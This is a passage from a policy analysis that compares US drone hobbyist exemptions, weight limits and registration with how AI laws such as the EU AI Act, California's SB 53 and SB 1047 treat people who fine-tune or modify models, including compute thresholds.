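| Near airports | Notify the airport | Get authorization first |
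| Height | No limit in the statute | 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace, with exceptions since 2024 |
| Registration | Required from December 2015, struck down in May 2017, restored in December 2017 | Required |
| Safety test | None | Required |
| New FAA rules | Barred if the aircraft met every condition | Allowed if they apply to drones generally |

Hobbyists lost the protection against new rules but gained the right to fly with goggles if an observer stands beside them and watches the aircraft. Hobbyists who break any condition of the exemption must follow all the general drone rules. The FAA later withdrew its 2014 interpretation because the provision it interpreted no longer existed.

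Congress also had to stretch the meaning of "recreational purpose". A companion provision says that a school or university flying a drone for education or research has a recreational purpose, though research isn't recreation in the ordinary sense. Legislators wanted universities to have the lighter rules, and the exemption covered only recreational flying.

The main complaint in 2018 was about the 400-foot height limit. Some model gliders and large aeroplanes fly well above it at club fields, and EAA (2018), the association for people who build their own aircraft, supported the Academy's objection. Congress resolved much of that objection in May 2024. Flyers at approved sites may now go above 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace with prior authorization, and may fly aircraft of 55 pounds or more under standards that a hobby organization writes and the FAA approves. The same amendments tightened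 other parts of the exemption. A hobby organization now needs the FAA's recognition to count as one, and the FAA may make general rules on any of the exemption's operating limits, while the earlier text covered only updates to those limits.

### Who escapes AI law, and how

Legislators have mostly avoided purpose-based exemptions in AI law. The closest provisions are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and they apply to hobbyists in several ways.

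People who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity have no duties as users under the EU AI Act. This exemption is the nearest equivalent of "strictly for hobby or recreational use", but it covers only using a system. Someone who publishes one becomes a provider, a role with its own duties. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts the system to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, or to a prohibited one. The open-source exemption also does not cover the Act's transparency duties, for example on chatbots and deepfakes.

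The Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models, which include most of the base models that hobbyists modify. An open-source developer of such a model need not write the technical documentation that other developers must write for regulators and customers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model to have if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A hobbyist who fine-tunes one of these models rarely takes on its developer's duties, because under the European Commission's guidelines this happens only when the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

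Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, criticizes Article 2(12) for not precisely defining an open-source AI system. She argues that this encourages "openish" releases by developers who want the exemption without giving users the full freedoms of open source. She also finds the exemption very limited in scope and thinks the Act discourages people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe. As with Section 336, legislators had a particular community in mind and others claimed the exemption. But drone buyers claimed the hobby exemption out of ignorance, whereas the companies that publish "openish" models can afford lawyers, so better public education would not help much here.

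A licence is easier to check than a purpose, because anyone can read it on the model's page, but it is no better as a measure of danger. A free licence lets people copy, change and share a model, which makes a harmful one impossible to withdraw. To deal with this, the Act removes the exemption for particular uses and for the largest models. In May 2026 the EU agreed to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. If the ban is added to the Act's list of prohibited practices, a free licence will not exempt these apps. For most other uses, the Act's effect on open-source developers is still hard to judge, because amendments have postponed many of its provisions from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028.

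California and New York have each passed a safety law for advanced AI that exempts hobbyists by applying only to very large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers people who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fine-tuning an existing model counts toward the compute total, but a person must have used that much computing power themselves to be a "frontier developer", so a hobbyist who spends a weekend fine-tuning someone else's very large model is not covered. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators then amended to resemble California's law, has a similar scope.

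A separate California law, AB 2013, does cover hobbyists. Since January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system, or a substantially modified version of one, publicly available to Californians has had to publish documentation of the training data. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, and the requirement applies to developers of any size, even if the system is free.

An exemption by size, as in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, avoids the FAA's biggest problem, because nobody uses 10^26 operations by accident and no hobbyist will mistake which side of the line they are on. But neither safety law gives the state any authority over small modifiers, however dangerous their modifications. If amateurs one day do serious damage with small models, regulators in both states will be where the FAA was in 2015, with a new population of users and a safety law not written for them. The regulators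 will still have the ordinary criminal law on fraud, hacking and sexual images.

### The fine-tuning line in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, directly addressed people who modify models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In the summer of 2024 its sponsors added a provision that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would count as the developer of a new model and take on a developer's duties. Fine-tuning that fell short of either threshold would produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer would remain partly responsible. Before releasing a model, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and consider in testing what other people's modifications might make possible.

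No hobbyist was close to the bill's $10 million threshold. Hugging Face suggests a budget of up to $40 for fine-tuning a mid-sized model, and the threshold was 250,000 times that. The bill in effect exempted amateurs and required the company that published the weights to anticipate what they might do, which is consistent with the argument that most of the danger comes from the original release. It also limited the duty to shut a model down to copies that the developer controlled, since nobody can shut down the rest.

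Companies that publish open models objected that they would be held responsible for what strangers did with their models, and that a cautious company would respond by keeping its weights private. The objection has force. "Reasonable care" is a milder standard than automatic liability, but a developer cannot know beforehand what a court will think reasonable when someone else has retrained the model on data the developer never saw. The $10 million threshold also failed to match the danger. Removing a model's refusals or teaching it about pathogens may cost far less, and the bill would have placed no duties on the person who did either.

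When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he criticized the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. His criticism was about models in general, but it applies especially well to the $10 million threshold.

### Testing for recreation after publication

If an AI law contained a hobby exemption like the 2012 one for drones, a regulator would have to decide who qualified. The FAA could at least ask one person about one flight, because the operator's purpose was the flight's purpose. But any number of people can use a published model, for purposes its modifier may not share. Someone who fine-tunes a storytelling model for fun and posts it for free would pass any ordinary test of recreation, even if a gang downloaded the model the next day to write fraudulent messages. The regulator would be using one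 person's motive to judge risks that come from thousands of others.

Whether a modifier earns money is not much of a guide to risk. Someone who sells a medical billing model to three clinics knows who the customers are and can send them a corrected version, while a hobbyist who gives away an "uncensored" model may reach fifty thousand strangers. If anything, the hobbyist's release carries more risk. Mixed motives would also make a hobbyist exemption hard to apply. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA sell custom models, and other modifiers presumably publish to impress employers. By the FAA's reasoning about free delivery, much of this activity would serve a business.

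The EU already faces a mild form of the problem. Under the AI Act's preamble, the open-source exceptions don't cover components that people sell or otherwise earn money from, but posting a component on an open repository does not by itself count as earning money. An ordinary upload to a model hub is therefore protected, while a modifier who charges for support or for early access to the next version is much closer to losing the exceptions.

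Regulators could establish whether someone published a modified model more easily than why they modified it. Publication happens at a particular time, usually on a public website, and cannot be undone. A law could exempt people who modify models on their own machines for their own use, and apply its duties only when they release the result. Section 336 did something similar when it protected model aircraft still under development from FAA rules. The exemption would also cover a few criminals preparing attacks, but a duty to fill in a form would be unlikely to stop them.

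### Exemptions that lapse

Garland's opinion shows that Section 336 was a conditional exemption, like Section 44809, which replaced it, although it is often described as unconditional. It stopped applying to anyone who broke its conditions, and thousands of flyers broke them without noticing. The main changes in 2018 were that the FAA could also make rules for people who kept the conditions, and that most of the conditions now concern things an officer can check, such as a registration number or proof of a passed test.

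An exemption that lapses when someone breaks its conditions also needs other rules to take its place. A hobbyist who breaks the rules of Section 44809 becomes subject to Part 107, which is workable, whereas one who broke the conditions of Section 336 before 2016 faced a near-ban. AI modifiers in California would be subject to little more than AB 2013, which makes them describe their training data but does not limit what they may train on or release. People have little reason to keep the conditions of an exemption from so light a duty. A lapsing exemption makes more sense in the EU, which has a fuller rulebook.

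Even when rules exist, someone has to check that people follow them. Ravich quotes a 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who examined the permits the FAA gave commercial drone operators before Part 107. The FAA did not verify that permit holders met or even understood the conditions. The auditors found some operators flying without the pilot's licence their permit required, and others who did not know they could not fly at night.

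A drone pilot who loses the exemption must follow the stricter rules from the next flight, which is soon enough for most purposes. The larger difficulty with models is that if a modifier breaks a condition by publishing a dangerous one, the stricter rules apply only after strangers have the file. A takedown or a fine can then only discourage future publishers.

The conditions would therefore have to concern things that modifiers know before they upload anything, such as which base model they started from and what data they trained it on. A requirement to name the base model would be easy to meet and fairly easy to enforce on a hub. A requirement not to train on certain dangerous biological data would matter far more, but a regulator would struggle to check it because the data does not come with the weights. It would mostly serve to make the publisher's guilt clear afterwards.

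Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a hobbyist's freely licensed system to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, while the hobbyist stays exempt. This rule suits copied files better than anything in the drone statutes. Under US drone law, the person who breaks the condition of the exemption is always the person who loses it, because only one person is flying. With models, these can be different people, so the law has to specify which of them it applies to. The EU's approach is fair to hobbyists but does nothing about users who never intended to comply.

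Hobbyists have reason to distrust an exemption if the regulator can shrink it year by year by writing new rules. Congress gave drone hobbyists a small safeguard. The FAA may apply general rules to them, but Section 44809 gives it no new power to require permission before a flight, beyond the permissions already listed there. An AI law could similarly let an agency set general duties for publishing models without letting it require a licence from people who modify them at home.

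## Weight limits, compute limits and when a modifier becomes the maker

A law can also exempt things because they are small. In the United States, a recreational flyer does not have to register a drone that weighs 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less, and its manufacturer does not have to equip it with Remote ID. AI laws set similar limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Such limits are useful only if they roughly track danger, which weight does fairly well for a falling drone but compute does badly for a modified model.

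### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

In October 2015 the FAA asked 25 organizations, including the Academy of Model Aeronautics, DJI, Walmart and the airline pilots' union, how drone registration should work. They had a month and did most of the work in three days of meetings. The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) includes the full calculation behind the weight limit.

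The members started from an estimate that an object carrying 80 joules of energy, roughly that of a one-kilogram bag of sugar after a fall of eight metres, has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. MITRE, a US research organization, had reported the estimate, which came from a 2010 study by the UK's defence ministry.

The next step was to find the weight at which a falling drone carries that much energy. A drone that loses power speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, then falls at a steady speed. For a drone of mass m:

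speed² = 2mg / (ρSC)

energy = ½ × m × speed² = m²g / (ρSC)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area the drone presents to the air, and C is its drag coefficient, which depends on its shape. The task force assumed a C of 0.3 and a drone of 10 by 20 centimetres, which makes S 0.02 m². At 80 joules the formula gives a mass of 245 grams and a speed of 25.6 metres per second, about 57 miles an hour. The task force rounded these to 250 grams and 25 metres per second.

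Finally, the members estimated how often such a drone would kill someone:

deaths per flight hour = (A × D × E × L) / T

A is the drone's area, again 0.02 m². D is the number of people per square metre, 0.0039, which is 10,000 per square mile and typical of a dense city. E is the share of people outdoors and exposed, 0.2. L is the chance that a hit is fatal, 0.3, and T is the average number of hours between failures, 100. The result is 4.7 × 10^-8, or about five deaths in every 100 million flight hours. The task force found this rate acceptable because it lay between the rate regulators accept for airlines, about one in a billion, and the actual rate in private flying, about five in 100,000.

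This last step is weaker support for 250 grams than it seems. Weight affects the result mainly through L, which cannot exceed 1. If every hit were fatal, the estimate would rise to about 16 deaths per 100 million hours, still some 300 times lower than the rate for private flying. A heavier drone would usually be bigger too, but even with four times the area and every hit fatal, the rate would be about 80 times lower. Almost any hobby drone would therefore have passed the task force's own comparison. The legal site Lawfare noted that the task force gave no risk figures for other weights. The limit depends instead on the choice of 80 joules. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) explains that, in making this choice, the members were content to leave almost unregulated a class of drones that they assumed would kill three in ten people hit on the head.

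Some members thought 250 grams too strict, because it would make people register toys and so make the scheme less credible. Others wanted no exemption at all. Several pointed out that other countries had chosen one or two kilograms, and that birds averaging four pounds very rarely bring down aircraft, though billions of them share the airspace. The groups representing crewed aviation had the most serious complaint, that the calculation covered only people on the ground even though the FAA feared collisions with aircraft most. It left out those collisions because nobody had good data on what a drone does to an engine or a rotor.

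The members agreed that the limit was for registration only, and that the FAA should not base other rules on it unless safety required this. Within months, another FAA committee used it in proposed rules for flights over people. According to *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016), the committee proposed four classes of small drone, the lightest of which was again 250 grams or less. A heavier drone could enter the second class if it had at most a 1% chance of seriously injuring someone it hit. The FAA's 2021 rules on Remote ID and on flights over people both kept the 250-gram limit.

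### What a scale can and cannot settle

Although the 250-gram limit was set in haste, it has been practical. An owner or a police officer can check it on a kitchen scale. It covers everything on board, so a bigger battery or an object to drop counts toward it. By the task force's formula, a drone of the same size but twice the weight lands with four times the energy. The limit also does not go out of date as a measure of injury, since a 250-gram drone hits as hard today as it did in 2015.

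Manufacturers soon designed for the limit. In 2019 DJI released the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighed 249 grams. In Japan, where the rules then started at 200 grams, it sold a version weighing 199 grams. These drones complied with the rules and probably made the skies a little safer, because the limit gave DJI a reason to make its product lighter. But a buyer could now get a drone with a good camera and a range of several kilometres without registering.

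The UK responded by lowering the weight at which people must pass an online test to fly a drone outdoors. Since January 2026 the limit has been 100 grams, down from 250. The person responsible for a drone of 100 grams or more must also register if it has a camera. The Civil Aviation Authority wanted the growing number of people with light but capable drones to learn the rules.

The UK's new 100-gram limit makes more sense as a response to what small drones can now do, such as film a neighbour or reach an airport approach. The risk of injury to people below does not explain it. Under the task force's assumptions, a 100-gram drone lands with about 13 joules, a sixth of the 80 joules the task force started from. A real drone of that weight would be smaller than assumed and fall somewhat faster, but it would still land with well under 80 joules. Weight is a poorer guide to privacy and airport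 risks than to injury, and a limit set for those risks will need revising as the technology improves.

### Who counts as the maker of a drone

Remote ID puts duties on drone producers, so the FAA had to decide when a hobbyist counts as one. Its December 2019 proposal exempted "amateur-built" drones, using a definition from crewed aviation. The hobbyist had to have fabricated and assembled the "major portion" of the drone, solely for education or recreation. People who build their own aeroplanes know this as the 51% rule.

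The requirement that an amateur build more than half of the aircraft suited drones badly, because hardly anyone makes motors, batteries or flight boards at home. A typical builder buys the parts, solders them together and spends several evenings adjusting the software. It is unclear whether that amounts to more than half of the drone, or whether to count hours, cost or components. Hobbyists objected, and the final rule of January 2021 dropped the requirement. The FAA renamed the category "home-built" and defined it as covering drones that an individual built solely for education or recreation, so a builder may now buy every part.

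The EU has a similar category, the privately built drone, which someone assembles or makes for their own use. It excludes drones assembled from a single ready-to-assemble kit. A privately built drone under the 250-gram limit with a top speed below 19 metres per second may fly near uninvolved people, but not over crowds. A heavier one must stay 150 metres away from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

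A person who types one sentence to an AI agent and receives a fine-tuned model twenty minutes later has done less than someone who assembles a kit, so the logic of the kit exclusion would exclude them too. But exempting only modifiers who did most of the work would repeat the FAA's abandoned proposal. The EU's phrase "own use" is a better starting point for models, because it stops applying when the maker passes on what they made.

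### Changing an aircraft that someone else made

Most people who modify AI models are more like owners who alter a finished aircraft than people who build a drone from parts. Crewed aviation has long had rules for such alterations, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung offer them as a possible model for AI in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

In the US and the EU, nobody may use an aircraft commercially without a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to change a certified design, for instance by adding upturned wingtips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test how the new part affects the whole aircraft, since a sound wingtip on an unsuitable wing is dangerous. Regulators treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or handling. For a large change,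 such as a redesign of the flight control software, they may require a new type certificate.

Under this system, whether a change counts as large or small depends on its effect on the aircraft, not on how much work it took. A month of work on a cabin might not affect flight at all, while an hour's work on the controls could cause a crash. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI models, in which minor updates need little or no oversight and major ones need a new evaluation. This would be harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of aviation's list of properties that engineers know how to measure. Aviation also has licensed companies making a manageable number of changes, while Hugging Face receives around 200 new versions of Alibaba's models alone each day.

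### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission instead measures the work that goes into a modification. The AI Act left open when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on the paperwork that goes with the role. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier in principle becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

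Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so a modifier may be unable to calculate a third of it. If the modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The rule applies only to outside modifiers. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the result is legally still the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

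The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the model has systemic risk, that modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, including safety evaluations and reporting serious incidents.

For most language models, the Commission suggests estimating compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

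A token is a word or part of one. During training, each token takes about two operations per model weight to process and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The formula comes from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model with 8 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 30 million tokens, about as much text as a couple of hundred novels. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 8 billion × 30 million, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Suppose the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount, since most of the language models in the Commission's examples were trained on 10 to 36 trillion. That training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, half a million times as much as the fine-tuning. The number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so in this case the rule compares only the two amounts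 of text.

The table shows how far the hobbyist is from each threshold. The times are based on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip, running at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

| | FLOP | Tokens, for a model of 8 billion weights | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist's fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10^18 | 30 million | 50 minutes |
| Line in the Commission's earlier draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | 70 billion | 11 weeks |
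| Fallback line, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 700 billion | 2 years |
| One third of the original compute | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | 15 years |
| Training the original model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 15 trillion | 46 years |

A hobbyist would rarely use a chip so efficiently, but even a run ten times slower would finish overnight. The draft threshold described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* would also have excluded hobbyists. The European Commission expects few modifiers to qualify as providers for now, and writes in its *General FAQ* that they do so "only in exceptional circumstances".

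Oddly, the fallback makes people who modify a model take on duties for it sooner when its developer discloses less. In this example, a modifier who knows the original compute may use up to 5 trillion tokens without becoming a provider, but one who does not know it may use only 700 billion. The lower limit won't affect hobbyists, but it might affect a start-up.

The way the Commission counts compute could also surprise people who merge models. To assess whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that went into it. Read literally, this means that a person who averages the weights of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, has made a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, possibly on a home computer. If a developer instead distills a stronger model by training a small one on its answers, the compute used to train the stronger model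 does not count, even though the small model acquires its abilities.

### Why the compute of a modification is a poor guide to harm

The hobbyist in the example would use the same compute to train the model on 30 million tokens of recipes as on 30 million tokens about growing dangerous viruses. But a university group that trains the same model on 6 trillion tokens to teach it a dozen more languages becomes a provider. Most of what a modified model can do comes from its original training, and a small amount of the right data can redirect that ability or remove the model's safeguards.

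Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others of ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools such as a web browser. The study estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. For most of the techniques, the estimate was more than five times the original training compute, and for many it was more than twenty times. Yet fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute. So a modification can match the gain from five times the training compute while using a thirtieth of the compute at which the Commission's rule begins to apply. The study dates from 2023, and a gain on a benchmark is not the same as a gain in danger, but the mismatch is so large that the rule is a poor measure of risk even with these caveats.

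An inspector can weigh a drone, but nobody can reliably tell from a modified model's file how much compute the modification used, so a regulator would depend on the modifier's own records. A drone's weight also includes every added part, no matter who added it, whereas the one-third rule appears to count each outsider's contribution separately. If four people in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, the final model has had twice the original's training compute, but none of the four has exceeded the one-third limit.

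The Commission's one-third threshold is defensible because the Commission was mainly deciding who should write documents. Someone who has fine-tuned a model for fifty minutes has little to add to its developer's paperwork, and making thousands of hobbyists try would achieve nothing. The threshold is also far easier to apply than "major portion". It is harder to defend for systemic risk. The Commission justifies it partly by arguing that the original developer cannot foresee how such large modifications change the risk. That implies the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful for open-weight models, whose developers don't control the data that others use to modify them. Officially, the threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, but its public summary mentions no other way for a modification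 to count as significant.

### Compute as a measure of whole models

Compute works better for judging a whole training run than a modification, but developers now question its use even for whole runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for research. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

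According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on that compute threshold alone had left July's break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a rival's would be, though outsiders cannot check his belief while other laboratories keep their figures secret.

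In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, so the strongest may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable model would take about that much even with the latest methods. If he is right, regulators can still use a compute threshold to identify the few most dangerous base models, provided that they keep lowering it.

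A small experiment shows how quickly such a line can become outdated. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public data and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. With at most 10^19 FLOP per model, the 2025 data made compute go twelve times as far as the 2019 data did, and the newer methods made it go 3.7 times as far. If the two gains multiply, the same amount of compute went over forty times as far in 2025 as in 2019. The tests were easy, and the models were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned, but hobbyists can afford 10^19 FLOP. The result also suggests that a regulator interested in small modifications would learn more by looking at the data than at the compute.

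Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further. Laboratories can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, but it is little use for judging modifiers, because nearly everything they do happens after pretraining.

### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three broad approaches, which a government could combine. One is to put duties directly on modifiers, such as registering, keeping documents up to date, testing the changed model and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer, and would learn who the modifiers are. But there are a great many modifiers, and the cost of complying would fall hardest on the smallest. Some would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply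 or did not expect anyone to check. Many also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it.

The government could instead put the duties on the original developer. The developer might have to test what modifications could make possible, leave a safety margin for them, screen customers who want to fine-tune, and monitor what they do. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already do. But a developer might respond by forbidding useful modifications, or by storing and reading customers' data for long periods. A company could also evade a ban on certain training data by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. Most importantly for hobbyists, Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models, so the main tools left would be testing and safety margins before release.

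Under the lightest approach, governments would add no new duties and would only clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. Negligence law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it imposes liability only for harm that has happened. But a victim would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm and that its maker had been careless, which is difficult when the maker holds all the information. Guidance costs little to publish and lets a government try out a requirement before making it law, but the people most likely to cause trouble are unlikely to read it.

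The authors recommend voluntary guidance at once, duties on original developers as regulation arrives, and duties on modifiers only if the first two prove insufficient. For that last stage they sketch a test:

- The original model must itself be subject to regulation.
- The modifier must either have knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way, or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.
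- Such a reason might be a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or the use of substantial compute, perhaps a tenth of the amount that brings a base model under regulation.

Modifiers who met the test would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

This is a better test than the one-third rule because it depends mostly on what the modification does. The compute part would rarely matter to amateurs. If regulation of base models started at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that would be about 700,000 times the compute used in the example hobbyist's run. But the safeguards part would cover many amateurs. People who make "uncensored" models for horror stories knowingly alter safeguards, so if the base model were regulated, each would have to register and make a safety case that few could write. People who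 damage safeguards by accident would not be covered, although the resulting file may be just as easy to misuse.

### Testing for ability or purpose

Williams and colleagues want any criterion to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. Directly testing a modified model's abilities is the best proxy for risk but the hardest to measure. The modifier cannot run the test until the work is finished, though this matters little if the duty begins at publication. The larger problem is that some tests require skills a hobbyist lacks. A hobbyist could run a public set of programming questions overnight, but could not safely find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

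Tests based on purpose or data are easier to apply. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, for example, includes an offence covering AI models optimized to produce sexual images of children, regardless of the compute used. Since such a model has no innocent hobby use, the offence would catch few people by mistake. But these tests are harder to apply in biology. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between data on biological weapons and ordinary biological data, and a student's model trained on virology papers might fall on either side.

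The FAA faced a similar choice between a crude number and an expensive test when it wrote its 2021 rules for flights over people, and it used both. Drones of 0.55 pounds or less qualify by weight if they have no exposed blades that could cut skin. Somewhat heavier drones qualify if the injury a collision would cause stays below a set severity. The manufacturer, not the person flying, does the tests and declares the result for every unit it sells.

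The AI equivalent would be a declaration by the original developer. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers from their test if the developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. This would need evidence like OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing it. Hobbyists could then do as they liked with any model on the list, which would give them a good reason to prefer those models. But the FAA can withdraw its acceptance of a manufacturer's declaration, and a drone that passed one year will not hit harder the next. A model that stayed safe through every attempt to make it dangerous in 2026 might become dangerous with the cheaper data and better methods of 2028, when copies would already be widespread.

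## Registration, clubs and approved places

A US hobbyist whose drone weighs more than 250 grams must register with the FAA. Every recreational flyer, regardless of the drone's weight, must also pass a short safety test and follow a hobby organization's safety guidelines. These duties apply to the person, so a regulator could copy them for people who modify AI models without measuring anything about the models. Whether copying them is worthwhile depends partly on what they have achieved among drone flyers. There is less evidence of that than one might infer from the FAA's large totals.

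### How a hobbyist registers

Owners register on the FAA's DroneZone website. According to the FAA's *How to Register Your Drone*, they must supply a home address, a postal address if different, an email address, a phone number, the drone's make and model, and its serial number if it has Remote ID. Registration costs $5, paid by card, and lasts three years. If the owner is under 13, someone aged 13 or over must register for them. Anyone flying the drone must carry the registration certificate, on paper or on a phone, and show it to any police officer who asks.

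A hobbyist puts one registration number on every drone they own, while a commercial operator registers each drone separately and pays $5 for each. The FAA proposed in 2019 to make hobbyists register every aircraft too, but dropped this from its final Remote ID rule, according to the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Summary of FAA's Final Rule on Remote ID*. The registry therefore counts hobbyists, not their aircraft, although since Remote ID, owners have had to list drones that have the Remote ID signal built in. Someone who uses a separate broadcast module lists only the module, and can move it between aircraft.

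The registration number has to be on the outside of the drone. Until February 2019 an owner could put it inside the battery compartment, but the FAA ended this because an officer who opened a suspicious drone to read the number might set off a hidden explosive. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *FAA Registration 101* says the purpose is to let the FAA or the police connect an aircraft with its owner. That works when somebody has the drone in hand, such as after a crash. Nobody can read the number on a quadcopter 300 feet up, which is one reason the FAA later wanted drones to send a radio signal.

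The FAA doesn't check what people enter in its drone registry. A lawyer who helped John Taylor challenge the registry in 2015 criticised this on the Rupprecht Law website. The lawyer found that the registry was open to all the faults Congress had listed in 1988 in the FAA's older system of certificates, including fictitious names, stolen identification and the use of mail drops to hide an address. When the FAA proposed to tighten the older system in 1990, it received 373 comments, very few of them in favour. Most of the objectors thought that the changes would burden law-abiding people while criminals got round them.

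The law doesn't require owners to register recreational drones of 250 grams or less, but if an owner lists one in the FAA's DroneZone anyway, the drone loses its exemption from Remote ID, according to the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Updates on Remote Identification*. This discourages voluntary registration, and anyone designing a voluntary register of AI models should avoid creating the same disincentive.

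### Who registered and who did not

The registry opened on 21 December 2015. The Robot Report reported that the FAA would waive the fee for the first 30 days, and that failing to register could bring a civil penalty of up to $27,500 or a criminal fine of up to $250,000. Nearly 300,000 owners signed up in those 30 days. By early February the total had passed 325,000, and the FAA's head pointed out in a speech that this was more than the number of registered crewed aircraft in the country (Insurance Journal, 2016). He said the speed of registration proved that government and industry could work together.

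About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time a court struck the rule down in May 2017, according to *That Won't Fly*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. General Aviation News (2018) put the figure at 878,000 in January 2018, after Congress had restored the rule. No registration had yet reached its three-year expiry.

The FAA estimates in its 2026 forecast that hobbyists have registered more than 1.66 million times since 2015, but that only about 323,000 people held a valid registration in 2025. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gave 371,334 for that November. Both figures are less than half the number of hobbyists registered in January 2018. In an average month of 2025, 4,782 new owners registered and 7,689 cancelled or let their registration lapse.

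Some of them have presumably given up flying. The FAA thinks many people bought drones during the pandemic and lost interest. DroneXL (2021), a trade news site, noticed a sharp fall in registrations at the start of 2021 and suggested that owners may have forgotten to renew, or that fewer of them may have had drones above 250 grams. The timing fits forgetfulness, because registrations from December 2017, when the rule was restored, would have expired in December 2020. The second cause has probably mattered more since then, because many 249-gram drones now have good cameras.

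Nobody knows how many people fly heavier drones without registering. The FAA estimates that between 410,000 and 1.93 million recreational drones were active in 2025, but it bases every estimate on the registry, which leaves out people who never signed up. Even the central figure of about 1.6 million is doubtful, because multiplying the FAA's number of registrants by its average of three drones each gives just under a million. The lawyer in Taylor's case plotted registrations against the FAA's forecasts of hobby drones and found a large gap, which he took as proof that people would not register. Part of the gap exists because he compared owners with aircraft, and one owner may have several. Even so, the recreational count is almost certainly too low, according to DroneXL (2026), because many hobbyists don't know they have to register.

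### The free safety test

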